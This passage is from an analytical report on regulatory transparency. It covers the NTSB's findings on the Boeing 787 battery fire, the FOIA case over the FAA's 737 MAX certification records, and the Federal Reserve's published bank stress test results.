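The battery's manufacturer, the Japanese company GS Yuasa, made the prediction. It had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use and none had failed, so it used a statistical method to estimate a failure rate from zero failures. The NTSB accepted that this was normal practice for parts working under similar conditions. But investigators found no documented comparison between conditions at an industrial site and those on an aircraft, such as repeated changes in altitude.

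Boeing also underestimated how serious a failure would be. In its 2009 safety assessment, it treated overcharging as the only known cause of a battery fire. It assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would make that cell release smoke but would not spread to the other seven, whereas in Boston the failure spread through the battery.

That assumption rested heavily on the test of November 2006. GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a fully charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell heated up and smoke came out, but the neighboring cells only got warmer. The NTSB identified several reasons not to rely on this result:

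- GS Yuasa did not run the test at the battery's maximum operating temperature of 158°F.
- It used a prototype that differed from the final design.
- The battery case was not electrically grounded, as it would be on the aircraft.
- One trial could not show whether the result was repeatable. The companies said they had done other nail tests, but had no records of them to show investigators.

Later tests confirmed that a failure in one cell could spread to others. Japanese investigators drove a nail into one cell in each of three batteries. The failure spread in the two that were grounded and connected to a charger, as on the aircraft, but not in the ungrounded one. In a test for the NTSB, the failure spread to every cell even without grounding when the battery was at its maximum operating temperature.

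Boeing had not stated or justified its assumption in the safety assessment, although the draft FAA guidance it was following called for both. Boeing's authorized representatives and FAA engineers reviewed the document and missed the omission. The FAA therefore never required a test in which one cell went into thermal runaway. None of the agreed documents linked each special condition to the assumptions and tests meant to satisfy it. The available minutes of the monthly meetings between the FAA and Boeing contained no discussion of the assumption.

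The NTSB blamed the incident on Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit, and on the FAA's failure to notice this. A joint FAA and Boeing team was more favorable in March 2014, finding that the 787 "was soundly designed" and had met its intended level of safety. That team reviewed the whole aircraft, so it could be right about most of the design and still say too little about the battery. Outsiders could compare the two accounts because the NTSB had published the details.

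The NTSB could not establish what had caused the first short circuit, and neither could the Japanese investigators, according to FlightGlobal's *JTSB fails to pinpoint cause of 2013 ANA 787*. France's investigators thought the NTSB had overemphasized possible manufacturing defects, and the NTSB printed their objections in an appendix.

The public rule was strong enough, because a battery that met the second special condition would not have burned as the one in Boston did. The mistake was in the evidence of compliance, which outsiders could not see when the FAA approved the aircraft. We can't know whether publishing that evidence would have prevented the failures, since several qualified reviewers had read the assessment and missed the problem. But they were mainly aviation specialists working with a new technology. Other industries already had standard methods for finding a cell's safe temperature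 limit, and an engineer familiar with them might well have questioned a conclusion that depended on a single nail-penetration test.

Boeing's redesign also addressed one of the pilots' original worries. It sealed the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke and gas out of the aircraft, and added insulation between the cells. The FAA let the 787 fly again in April 2013. After smoke appeared under a Japan Airlines 787 at Narita in January 2014, the public again received an account of the battery event, this time from a regulator, in the Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014).

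### Why accident investigators can publish

The NTSB released a good deal of information before its final report. It published an interim factual report in March 2013, two months after the Boston fire, and questioned Boeing, the FAA and the suppliers at a two-day hearing in April. It also put detailed technical reports in a public file. The final report followed in late 2014, about five years after Boeing wrote the safety assessment.

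The NTSB works under a different disclosure law from the FAA. It must generally make the records it receives available on request, according to Counsel Stack's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information*, though it may withhold what the Freedom of Information Act exempts. It may also disclose trade secrets to the public to protect health and safety, after notifying the company and letting it comment in writing or in a closed session. The NTSB can skip notice and comment if the delay would be harmful. In 2024 Congress extended this provision to the other confidential information that the Trade Secrets Act covers, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile. The provision allows these disclosures only for listed purposes and requires the NTSB to make them in a way that preserves confidentiality.

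The NTSB's role makes publication easier as well. It does not approve aircraft, so it has no earlier decision to defend, and Congress has told it to evaluate how well other agencies protect the public. It investigates causes without assigning legal blame, and people suing for damages cannot use its accident reports as evidence. Manufacturers therefore have less reason to resist publication, although the publicity may still hurt them.

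Companies also take part in the work. The NTSB's *Airworthiness Factual Addendum Testing* lists people from Boeing, GS Yuasa, Japan Airlines and Thales, the French firm that designed the power system containing the batteries. The companies can correct factual errors, but the NTSB writes the conclusions.

The disadvantage is that this process begins only after an accident or a serious incident. If a manufacturer has made an equally weak assumption about a part that hasn't failed yet, outsiders won't read about it.

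### The case for keeping the evidence private

A safety assessment can reveal how a part works, what it is made of and how often it fails. Rivals could use this information, much of which belongs to suppliers that compete for contracts from several manufacturers. GS Yuasa did not give even the NTSB the resolution settings for the scanner it used to inspect cells.

Secrecy may also help officials and manufacturers raise problems early. The FAA introduced issue papers because the two sides had been handling disputes in conversations and letters, and often didn't recognize unresolved problems until late in a project. If every draft became public, they might go back to settling disputes in conversation. Congress has accepted a similar argument for some other safety information. CustomsMobile's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information* reproduces a statute that bars the FAA from publishing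 certain reports and data. The usual reason for such protection is that people report mistakes more readily if they don't expect them to be publicized.

These are good reasons to protect engineering drawings and unfinished discussions, but they are weaker for a manufacturer's main safety assumptions once the FAA has accepted them. A rival would gain little from learning that Boeing expected a short circuit to stay within one cell, based on a single test. Boeing also had to submit some kind of safety case to get its certificate, so the FAA would have received the information even if Boeing had known it would be published. The FAA could publish a short memo on how a manufacturer had met each special condition, as it already does for findings of equivalent safety.

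The NTSB recommended that the FAA set up panels of independent experts, when practicable, to advise on how manufacturers should demonstrate the safety of new technology. The experts would join early enough to influence the tests, whereas a memo published at the time of approval would come too late. But the process would be more private, so outsiders would have to trust that the FAA had chosen the right experts and listened to them.

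### European practice

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has disclosure practices much like the FAA's. It publishes type certificate data sheets and consults the public on special conditions, but manufacturers' test reports and safety assessments normally stay private. Boeing's certification plan for the 787 covered EASA's requirements as well as the FAA's, and EASA validated the American certification. EASA's involvement did not bring the nail test to public attention before the batteries failed.

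The law on requests for documents may favor disclosure more in Europe than in the United States. EASA is an EU agency, so Regulation 1049/2001 applies to it, as it does to the European Medicines Agency. Under the PTC and MSD rulings, a manufacturer that objected to the release of a test report would have to explain the specific harm it expected. In the United States, after *Argus Leader*, it may need to show little more than that it has always kept such reports private. The question of what a manufacturer must show came up again in the dispute over the 737 MAX.

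## Aircraft certification: the Boeing 737 MAX documents

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the FAA published much more about its safety review than it normally does for a new design, but it withheld most of the technical evidence Boeing had submitted. FlyersRights, an airline passengers' group, sued for that evidence under the Freedom of Information Act, and in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the FAA could keep it private.

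### What Boeing had not disclosed

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed a few minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa and killed 157. The FAA grounded the model three days later.

The FAA eventually concluded that most of the causes involved flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward and higher, which made the plane more likely to stall in some conditions. Boeing designed MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. But one faulty sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly.

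The appeals court's ruling in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Judge Tatel, 2023) describes what regulators and pilots were told about MCAS. Boeing wanted pilots of the earlier 737 to qualify on the MAX after a few hours' training on a computer or tablet. It assured the FAA that MCAS could activate only in one unusual high-speed turn. A Boeing employee then realized that it also activated at ordinary flying speeds, and wrote, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." Boeing did not correct the mistake, and instead reminded the FAA of an agreement to leave MCAS out of the agency's report on pilot training. Airlines therefore trained their pilots with manuals and courses that contained no information about MCAS.

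The FAA's proposed rule *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) summarizes what later investigations found. During development, Boeing increased the distance MCAS could move the stabilizer from 0.55 to 2.5 degrees and extended its use to lower altitudes and speeds, without adequately telling the FAA. Boeing's safety assessments considered what would happen if MCAS activated once by mistake, but not if it did so repeatedly.

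FAA engineers had the safety assessment for the 787 battery but missed the weak assumption in it. With the MAX, they also lacked some of the facts. If the FAA had published its file when it approved the aircraft in 2017, readers could not have learned from it what Boeing had left out, but an outside engineer might have asked why the assessment considered only one activation.

### How the details came out

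Most of this became public through investigations, many of which appear in the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

| Date | Document | Route |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | The US National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations | Accident investigation |
| October 2019 | Joint Authorities Technical Review of the flight controls | Panel set up by the FAA |
| October 2019 | Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash | Accident investigation |
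| March 2020 | Ethiopia's interim report on the second crash | Accident investigation |
| June 2020 | The Transportation Department inspector general's history of the certification | Audit ordered by the Secretary of Transportation |
| September 2020 | House committee staff's report on the aircraft's design and certification | Congressional investigation |
| January 2021 | Boeing's agreement with federal prosecutors | Criminal case |

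The FAA invited experts from nine foreign aviation authorities to join the technical review, which was chaired by a former head of the National Transportation Safety Board. Boeing's agreement with prosecutors includes the employee's remark about lying to regulators. None of these investigators had to wait for the FAA to answer a FOIA request, and they could publish conclusions unfavorable to both Boeing and the FAA.

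But these documents mainly explained how the FAA came to approve the original design. To judge whether Boeing's new software was safe, the public depended on what the FAA chose to release.

### The FAA's summary and the public comments

On August 3, 2020, the FAA (2020) posted a preliminary summary of its review, addressed to foreign regulators and the general public. Three days later it proposed an airworthiness directive, an order requiring airlines to fix an unsafe condition. Anyone could comment until September 21. The agency also took comments on a draft report about pilot training until November 2. It lifted the grounding order on November 18.

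In the final version of its summary, the FAA (2020) lists seven safety issues and Boeing's correction for each. The new software compares readings from two sensors instead of relying on one. It also lets MCAS activate only once each time the sensors detect that the nose is too high, and limits its force so that pilots can still control the aircraft with the control column.

The FAA also reports that more than 40 of its staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review. They carried out about 50 hours of flight or simulator tests and analyzed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's tests. For the MCAS changes, the FAA made every compliance decision itself instead of delegating any to Boeing's engineers. Its findings still depended heavily on the company's testing.

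The FAA received about 230 submissions on the proposed directive, including some from pilots' unions, foreign regulators, FlyersRights and families of the people killed in Ethiopia. It made only minor changes in response, such as correcting two pilot checklists. Several commenters, including the families and Turkey's aviation authority, asked for more information. Some wanted all the data behind the decision, and others wanted particular items, such as the MCAS safety assessment with its fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures could combine into a serious one.

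The FAA refused to release the documents, citing the Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4, the FOIA exemption for confidential business information. It accepted that the public should know the basis for a rule, but did not accept that people must be able "to reconstruct for themselves the underlying technical analyses." It pointed to thirty comments on whether the MAX needed a third sensor, some with detailed engineering arguments, as evidence that it had published enough.

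Those comments show that outsiders understood the proposed design well enough to criticize it, but they could not check whether Boeing's tests and calculations supported the FAA's conclusions. The pilots' union had faced much the same limit when it commented on the 787 battery.

One commenter also asked to see objections that FAA employees had raised internally. The FAA replied that the final rule was its considered position.

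Lawmakers also asked for the safety assessments, the assumptions about pilots' response times and the key test data. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Letter to Administrator Stephen Dickson 11.13.2020* (2020), critics complained that the FAA was still refusing to provide them, and regretted that the lawmakers had not used a subpoena.

### What FlyersRights asked for

FlyersRights filed its FOIA request on October 31, 2019. It asked for records of the software changes that Boeing had submitted or the FAA had requested, descriptions of the flaws in MCAS and the proposed fixes, and any cost-benefit analysis of grounding the aircraft. It sued that December to get a faster response.

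According to the trial judge's opinion in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. et al. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Kollar-Kotelly, 2021), the FAA found 49,000 pages in response to FlyersRights' request. FlyersRights agreed to narrow the request to the records the FAA would rely on in deciding whether the MAX could fly again, which left 86 records totaling 9,443 pages. The judge had the FAA show these to Boeing, which objected to releasing information in 76 of them.

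By September 2020, two months before the MAX returned to service, the FAA had sent FlyersRights the remaining records. Apart from cover memos and letters, it had blacked out almost everything in them. In October it filed an index that now ran to 108 documents. The judge's breakdown covers 102 of these:

- The FAA released five in full.
- It released 22 with only the names of lower-level Boeing employees removed.
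- It redacted 38 for commercial reasons, or for both commercial and privacy reasons.
- It withheld 37 entirely, on the same grounds.

The withheld material included certification plans, flight test plans, safety analyses and Boeing's means of compliance. FAA specialists found most of Boeing's objections to disclosure valid. Where they disagreed, Boeing withdrew the objection and the FAA released the passage.

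The FAA now publishes some related records in its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, a web page for documents that many people have requested or that the agency considers of public interest. But the page's only listing for the safety analysis of the larger system that contains MCAS is a letter.

### Why FlyersRights lost

Judge Kollar-Kotelly ruled for the FAA in September 2021, and all three judges on the appeals panel agreed in June 2023. Under the Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* decision, FlyersRights had to accept that Boeing customarily kept this kind of information private, but it argued that Boeing could not have expected secrecy this time because officials had promised the public transparency.

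The head of the FAA had told a House committee that "transparency, open and honest communication" were among the keys to restoring trust. Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen on this subject." FlyersRights argued that a company loses its claim to confidentiality if the government explicitly tells it that its information will become public, and the FAA accepted that rule. But Tatel found no explicit promise to release these documents. In fact, the FAA's certification manual barred staff from releasing an applicant's proprietary data without its written permission.

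The trial judge had also found that the FAA told applicants in a circular that staff must protect their data, and that a 1982 agreement required the FAA to get Boeing's written permission before copying its information into certain FAA documents. Given these assurances, general statements about openness were unlikely to change Boeing's expectation of confidentiality. The result is legally sound, though people who heard the promises of openness had some reason to expect more than redacted pages.

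FlyersRights had a more promising argument about four documents containing the FAA's own comments, because Exemption 4 covers only information from outside the government. The FAA withheld two of the documents entirely, 79 pages of charts that it had drawn up with Boeing. It released the other two, eight pages in all, with redactions.

The appeals court relied on a 1979 case in which it had let an agency redact its own report because the text would have revealed a company's data. FlyersRights wanted to confine that principle to passages where officials repeat or summarize what a company has told them. It argued that officials' analysis of the information belongs to the government. Tatel answered that this distinction "appear[s] nowhere in the statute" and that the test is whether the agency's words would reveal the company's information. The FAA had given sworn evidence that they would, and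 by releasing parts of two documents it had shown that it could separate text that would reveal the company's information from text that would not.

FlyersRights thought a fifth document contained comments from Europe's aviation regulator, which had not objected to release. According to the FAA, Boeing had written the document, and it described the regulator's comments and Boeing's response. The trial judge therefore treated it as Boeing's information.

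FlyersRights also argued that Boeing's means of compliance were secret law, because the FAA had measured the MAX against them. Courts do not let an agency regulate by rules that it keeps from the public. Tatel replied that these methods were not binding, because Boeing had developed them for this aircraft and no regulation required the FAA to accept them again, whether from Boeing or another manufacturer. He left open whether the ban on secret law can ever override Exemption 4.

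Finally, FlyersRights argued that the FAA could have released more by separating Boeing's secrets from the rest. Courts presume that agencies have done this properly, and FlyersRights offered no evidence to the contrary. The FAA had sworn that further editing would leave only meaningless fragments. A paralegal at Boeing had described the tables of contents as "a roadmap" to the company's certification methods. That seems exaggerated for some of them, but FlyersRights would have needed evidence about particular pages to prove it.

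### What other agencies can take from the ruling

Anyone can bring a FOIA suit in Washington, so the D.C. Circuit's rulings matter to every federal agency. Under this ruling, an agency may redact even its own officials' comments if a reader could work out a company's confidential data from them. The Trade Secrets Act may even require the redaction, so the ruling may also keep an agency from publishing comments it wants to release.

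The ruling covers only part of a regulator's file. The Department of Justice's summary for other agencies repeats Tatel's point that an agency can sometimes release its analysis without revealing the information it is based on, and that Exemption 4 doesn't apply in those cases. The judges also didn't consider the results of tests that an agency runs itself, so the 1969 hearing aid decision is still useful to anyone seeking those results.

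The FAA put many of its comments in working charts alongside Boeing's technical data, where the two were hard to separate. It wrote its public summary in plainer terms, and the trial judge accepted that publishing those descriptions did not end the protection for the detailed safety analyses. An agency can therefore publish its main conclusions and reasons in a separate document and still keep the company's data private.

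Adopting publication rules before companies submit anything matters even more, and the FAA's concession about explicit notice strengthens the case for it. A regulator would also have to change any manual or agreement in which it promises confidentiality, as the FAA did.

FlyersRights did not invoke the foreseeable-harm rule in its appeal. Under that rule, an agency can withhold records only if it expects disclosure to cause actual harm. A future requester could invoke it, but it might not have changed the result here, because Boeing and the FAA had both predicted competitive harm.

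### Could outsiders check the recertification?

Engineers and other aviation specialists supported FlyersRights. AJOT's *FlyersRights aviation experts cast doubt on safety of Boeing 737 MAX ungrounding* puts their number at ten, and the trial judge, Kollar-Kotelly, cited sworn statements from six. The six wrote that without the withheld information it was "impossible" for them to express any view on the aircraft's safety. Kollar-Kotelly answered that a document's importance to outside reviewers has no bearing on whether FOIA requires its release.

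Paul Hudson, the president of FlyersRights, said after the appeal that Boeing and the FAA were "now immune from review by outside independent safety experts." Fierce Electronics' *How Boeing secrets in two deadly 737 MAX crashes are shielding FAA* also quotes him as saying the ruling "guts FOIA."

Both statements are too strong. The FAA had appointed an advisory board to review Boeing's changes. Its members came from the FAA, NASA, the Air Force and a federal transportation research center, and none had worked on the original certification. The FAA published the board's report and says it resolved every finding that the board considered necessary to resolve before the aircraft flew again. Foreign regulators examined the same data from Boeing and made their own decisions. So people outside the FAA checked the work, but governments had chosen all of them, and an engineer who distrusted those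 choices had no way to test the result.

In its 2020 directive, the FAA explained what happens if MCAS fails. A warning light comes on, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight, and the crew follows a checklist. The FAA says the aircraft can still fly and land safely. Gregory Travis, one of FlyersRights' experts, later complained that nobody had explained what a pilot should do if MCAS failed. He could read the FAA's explanation but not the failure analysis behind it.

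The critics have good reason to want that analysis in particular. Boeing made a mistaken assumption about the 787 battery in one safety assessment and failed to consider repeated MCAS activations in another. Outside reviewers could have found these errors by reading the assessments, though they might have missed them too.

Hudson wants Congress to require publication of basic safety information, including the flight test protocols and results from the MAX's recertification. That would release less than the whole file, since the software code and design drawings could stay private. Boeing would still object, because it regards its test methods as valuable in themselves.

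### Would publication make companies less candid?

The FAA warned in the directive that forced disclosure of manufacturers' data could have a "chilling effect that would make U.S. aviation less safe." Companies might supply only the minimum the law requires, or send details slowly when the agency urgently needs them. The FAA needed such information quickly after the Ethiopian crash, when it had three days of incomplete evidence before it grounded the fleet.

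Travis partly agreed. He told Fierce Electronics that companies would resist regulation if they expected their comments to become public, and he called for a middle ground with more protection for passengers.

The history of the MAX weakens the FAA's argument because it shows that confidentiality does not guarantee candor. Boeing expected confidentiality during the original certification and still misled the agency about MCAS, although it might have told the FAA even less if it had expected publication. The argument is stronger for warnings and early data that a company volunteers than for the safety assessment it must submit to get its certificate.

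### What manufacturers must now disclose

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which it passed in December 2020. Section 105 directs the FAA to require manufacturers of large airliners to submit five kinds of "safety critical information":

- how any system works, and how it can fail, if it can act without a command from the crew and affect the control, flight path or speed of the aircraft;
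- the same details for the autopilot and the automatic throttle, including how they show pilots which mode they are in;
- failures or operating conditions that the manufacturer expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results;
- any poor handling quality that would break the FAA's rules if software did not correct it;
- a safety assessment of the systems in the first two groups, and of any other system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

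MCAS would have fallen under the first and fourth headings, and Boeing would have had to submit a safety assessment of it under the fifth. Manufacturers must also report discoveries and design changes that would materially alter what they have already submitted. Boeing's increase in the power of MCAS would have been such a change.

The information must go to the FAA itself. Before the law passed, a manufacturer could sometimes give its safety assessment to an employee or company unit acting on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA interprets section 105 as prohibiting that for these submissions. Under the FAA's 2024 proposal, an applicant would have to submit the information within a year of applying or six months before the date it wants approval, whichever comes first. It would then have three business days to report a significant change. Companies with existing certificates would have to submit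 any relevant information they knew of and had not already disclosed.

The FAA expected the rule to cost little because companies already submitted much of this information. The main benefit would be that companies had to identify it clearly, making FAA engineers less likely to overlook it among thousands of pages. The agency has applied parts of section 105 through an interim policy since November 2023, and it issued a new notice, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*, in March 2026.

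Section 105 does not give the public a right to see the information it requires companies to submit. The confidentiality statute that CustomsMobile reproduces has a provision covering safety information that companies submit voluntarily. That provision shouldn't apply to compulsory submissions, but Exemption 4 probably protects most of them from disclosure after the FlyersRights ruling.

Some of the information could still reach the public through special conditions, which the FAA publishes in the Federal Register. The law also requires the FAA to check at several points during certification whether a change has made a system novel or unusual, in which case it may need to publish a special condition. The public might then learn about a future system like MCAS before the aircraft carried passengers, though the notice would not include the tests and calculations meant to show that the system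 was safe.

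## Bank stress tests: publishing results bank by bank

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and the main supervisor of large banking groups, publishes more of its conclusions than the FAA, which keeps an airliner's safety assessment private even after it approves the design. Every year the Fed publishes an estimate of how much each large bank it tested would lose in a severe recession. Officials kept findings like these secret until 2009, and they still don't publish most of what examiners learn inside the same banks.

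### From a recession to a capital ratio

A bank's capital, which absorbs losses, is roughly what its owners would have left if it paid all its debts. Supervisors usually measure it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. The main measure, the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, counts mostly shareholders' money and retained profits as capital. The minimum is 4.5%, and large banks must hold an extra buffer.

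The Federal Reserve starts each test by writing a scenario. For 2026 it imagined a global recession in which US unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices fall by 58%. It then feeds the scenario and data from the banks into its own models, whose details it has long kept partly secret (Federal Reserve, 2026). The models estimate each bank's income and losses over nine quarters. Projected loss rates vary widely by type of loan, and in the 2026 test they were 1.5% for ordinary US mortgages and 17.1% for credit card loans.

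First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, had the lowest ratio that year. According to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), it would earn $6.5 billion before losses but have to set aside $14.5 billion for bad loans. Losses of about $0.2 billion on securities and other items would bring the pre-tax loss to $8.2 billion. After taxes and other adjustments, the bank's CET1 ratio would fall from 11.2% to 6.7%. The bank passed because its ratio would stay above the 4.5% minimum. In most years, the size of the fall also helps determine how large a buffer the bank must hold.

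### The 2009 test

In early 2009 investors didn't know which American banks would survive. An official of the OCC (2010), a federal bank regulator, recalled that many markets "had virtually shut down". The Federal Reserve's chairman, Bernanke (2009), explained in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that investors expected heavy losses and were unusually unsure how heavy they would be.

That February the government announced a test of the 19 largest US banking groups, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. Each bank estimated what its losses and revenues would be in a deep recession. More than 150 examiners and analysts then spent ten weeks questioning the banks' assumptions, comparing the banks and running statistical models, and supervisors made the final estimates themselves.

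Supervisors normally kept their assessments of banks confidential, but in 2009 they published their stress test method on April 24 and the results on May 7. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) calls publication an "unusual step" and says supervisors hoped it would reduce uncertainty and restore confidence. According to the Federal Reserve, nobody had released supervisory information bank by bank before.

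The supervisors estimated that the 19 banks could lose about $600 billion over two years. Loan losses would come to 9.1% of their total loans, a higher rate than in any two-year period since 1920, including the Great Depression. Each bank needed enough capital to finish 2010 with a common equity ratio of at least 4% and a broader capital ratio of at least 6%. Nine banks already had enough. The other ten were $185 billion short at the end of 2008, but by May 2009 they had cut the shortfall to about $75 billion by selling businesses, converting other securities into common shares, and earning more than expected.

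| Bank | Shortfall at end of 2008 ($ billion) | Still to raise in May 2009 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 46.5 | 33.9 |
| Wells Fargo | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| GMAC | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Citigroup | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| Regions | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| SunTrust | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| KeyCorp | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Morgan Stanley | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Fifth Third | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| PNC | 2.3 | 0.6 |

Citigroup's figure changed most, partly because of an offer it had announced in February to exchange preferred shares. The banks supplied the information behind these adjustments, and the supervisors reviewed it. Because the Federal Reserve published the figures before and after the adjustments, readers could see how much difference the adjustments made.

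The ten banks had 30 days to write a plan and until November 9 to carry it out. The Treasury had firmly committed to provide capital to any bank that could not raise enough from private investors, and it already owned $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 banks. A bank could therefore appear on the list without investors concluding that it was about to collapse.

Within four days of publication, according to Bernanke, several of the ten banks had announced plans to issue shares, and several planned to borrow without a federal guarantee. By the November deadline, nine had the capital they needed. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, took more money from the Treasury. In a Federal Reserve (2013) speech, Bernanke called the test "one of the critical turning points in the financial crisis."

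Bernanke was judging his own agency's work, and the test was only one of several rescue measures. The government had also guaranteed bank debt, and the Federal Reserve was lending heavily. Goldstein and Leitner (2013), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, suspect that regulators published the results mainly to convince investors that the government's promise of capital was credible. If they are right, publication might have achieved much less without the promised capital.

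### Europe's tests

In July 2010 a committee of European supervisors published its own results for 91 banks. Only seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

A new agency, the European Banking Authority, tested 90 banks in 2011 and failed eight, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed comfortably that July. In October Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian business, and three governments agreed to guarantee borrowing by the rest of the group. Spain's Bankia also passed, and the Spanish government took it over the following year.

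The European supervisors had left out some of the risks that worried investors most. In 2010 they counted losses on government bonds that banks held for trading, but not on the much larger amounts that banks planned to hold to maturity. In 2011 they still did not assume that any government would default. Dexia's immediate problem was that it could not renew its short-term borrowing, a risk that a test of capital does not measure.

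*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) reports a widespread belief that the 2010 European test lacked credibility and did little for the supervisors' reputation. The paper argues that the American test succeeded largely because officials had announced in advance what a bank needed to pass and what would happen if it fell short. Europe also had no single fund ready to supply capital, so its officials had more reason to avoid finding large shortfalls.

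Publication did help analysts who doubted the official scenario in 2011. The European Banking Authority released more than 3,000 figures for each bank, including its holdings of each country's government bonds, so these analysts could assume a Greek default and calculate the losses themselves. The data behind a regulator's conclusion may therefore be more useful than the conclusion when the conclusion is wrong. Nobody outside Boeing, its suppliers and the FAA could do anything similar with the nail test on the 787 battery.

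### Did the US results tell investors anything new?

Economists usually use an event study to test whether published results told investors anything new. They estimate how much a bank's shares would normally have moved on a particular day, given how the whole market moved, and subtract this from the actual change. The difference is the abnormal return. If a regulator publishes something investors already know, abnormal returns should be close to zero.

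In work described on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, Morgan, Peristiani and Savino studied how investors reacted to the 2009 stress test of 19 banks. They found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would need capital, but learned from the results how much each bank needed. Shares did worse where the shortfall was larger than expected. These findings are plausible but rest on a small sample, made smaller because GMAC, one of the 19, had no publicly traded shares.

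A simple average of abnormal returns can also mislead. If one bank's shares rise by 4% on good results and another's fall by 4% on bad ones, the average is zero, although investors learned something about both. *Evaluating the information in the federal reserve stress tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2017) therefore measured the size of each movement, regardless of direction. Across a series of tests, it found significantly larger abnormal returns, and more trading, when the Federal Reserve published results. Banks with more debt and riskier business seemed to be affected more.

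This is good evidence that the results contained new information, but some of the reaction may have been to the Federal Reserve's decisions on whether each bank could pay its planned dividends, which in several years were announced at about the same time. The results may also become less informative as the tests are repeated. For banks tested in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. Even so, Hirtle, Kovner and Zeller studied later tests and concluded that publication was still giving investors new information.

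Neither study shows that publication did more good than harm. Goldstein and Leitner point out that governments often combine disclosure with other measures, as in 2009, which makes the effect of disclosure alone hard to measure.

### The 2026 results

The Federal Reserve published its latest stress test results at 4 p.m. on June 24, 2026, as the US stock market closed. All 32 banks passed. Together they would lose $708 billion in the test's hypothetical scenario, including $203 billion on credit cards. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimated that their combined ratio of common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital to risk-weighted assets would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% after a year, then recover to 12.7%.

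| Bank | Income before tax in the scenario ($ billion) | CET1 ratio at the start | Lowest CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Citizens | −8.2 | 11.2% | 6.7% |
| Ally | −3.1 | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Wells Fargo | −18.2 | 10.6% | 9.2% |
| JPMorgan Chase | −0.3 | 14.6% | 12.6% |
| Charles Schwab | 15.9 | 30.4% | 32.2% |

The results did not immediately change how much capital the banks must hold, because the Federal Reserve had frozen those requirements until 2027 while it revised its models. The Fed normally asks banks to wait two business days before announcing their dividend plans, so that they all have time to study their results, but it didn't this year because the requirements were frozen.

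Because every bank passed again, *Stress testing the stress tests* (Vigna, 2026) questions whether the tests were severe enough. The banks' combined capital ratio fell by less than in recent years, which the Federal Reserve attributes partly to higher interest income. Compared with the 2025 scenario, the economy shrank less (4.6% instead of 7.8%), but commercial property and share prices fell further. The comparison with 2025 is also imperfect because only 22 banks took part that year.

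If every bank passes a stress test, the banks could be strong or the test could be too easy. Ireland's banks passed the European test in July 2010, four months before the country needed an international bailout. The Federal Reserve helps readers judge how demanding the US test is by publishing each bank's projected loss rate on each type of loan. A reader who thinks 17.1% is too low for credit cards can try a higher rate and see which banks would come closest to the minimum capital ratio.

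### The costs of publishing

Goldstein and Sapra give little weight to the argument that disclosing a bank's results would help its rivals, which is the argument companies usually make against disclosing drug or aircraft findings. When a competitor learns a bank's secrets, it gains what the bank loses, so society may lose little or nothing. This reasoning is less convincing for drugs, where a company that expects rivals to copy its work may do less research.

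Publishing each bank's stress test results can have two benefits. Investors can charge risky banks more to borrow, which gives managers a reason to be careful. In the 1980s, by contrast, American savings and loan associations hid large losses from outsiders for years by valuing their mortgages at the original cost. Publication also makes it harder for supervisors to hide a weak bank's problems in the hope that it recovers. In the European tests, for example, everyone could see which banks the supervisors had passed.

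But more information does not always lead to better decisions, because people react to each other as well as to the facts. Goldstein and Sapra describe four ways in which publication could do harm:

- Banks insure one another against bad luck, and a bank that everyone knows to be weak can no longer get this insurance.
- Managers may choose loans that look good in the test over loans that are better in the long run.
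- Creditors may overreact to a published result.
- Traders may do less research of their own, so supervisors can learn less from share prices.

Overreaction occurs because a bank's creditors need to guess what other creditors will do. If enough of them withdraw their money, even a sound bank can fail. Goldstein and Sapra use a model in which each creditor has a private estimate of the bank's health and also sees a public one. The weight that creditors give their private estimate is

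β(1 − r) / [β(1 − r) + α],

where β is the precision of the private estimate, α is the precision of the public one, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much creditors care about acting like everyone else. Suppose both estimates are equally precise. A creditor who ignores the others (r = 0) gives each a weight of one half. If r is one half, the private estimate gets only a third of the weight and the public one gets two thirds, although it is no more accurate. An error in a published stress test can therefore do more damage than an equally large error in a private analyst's report.

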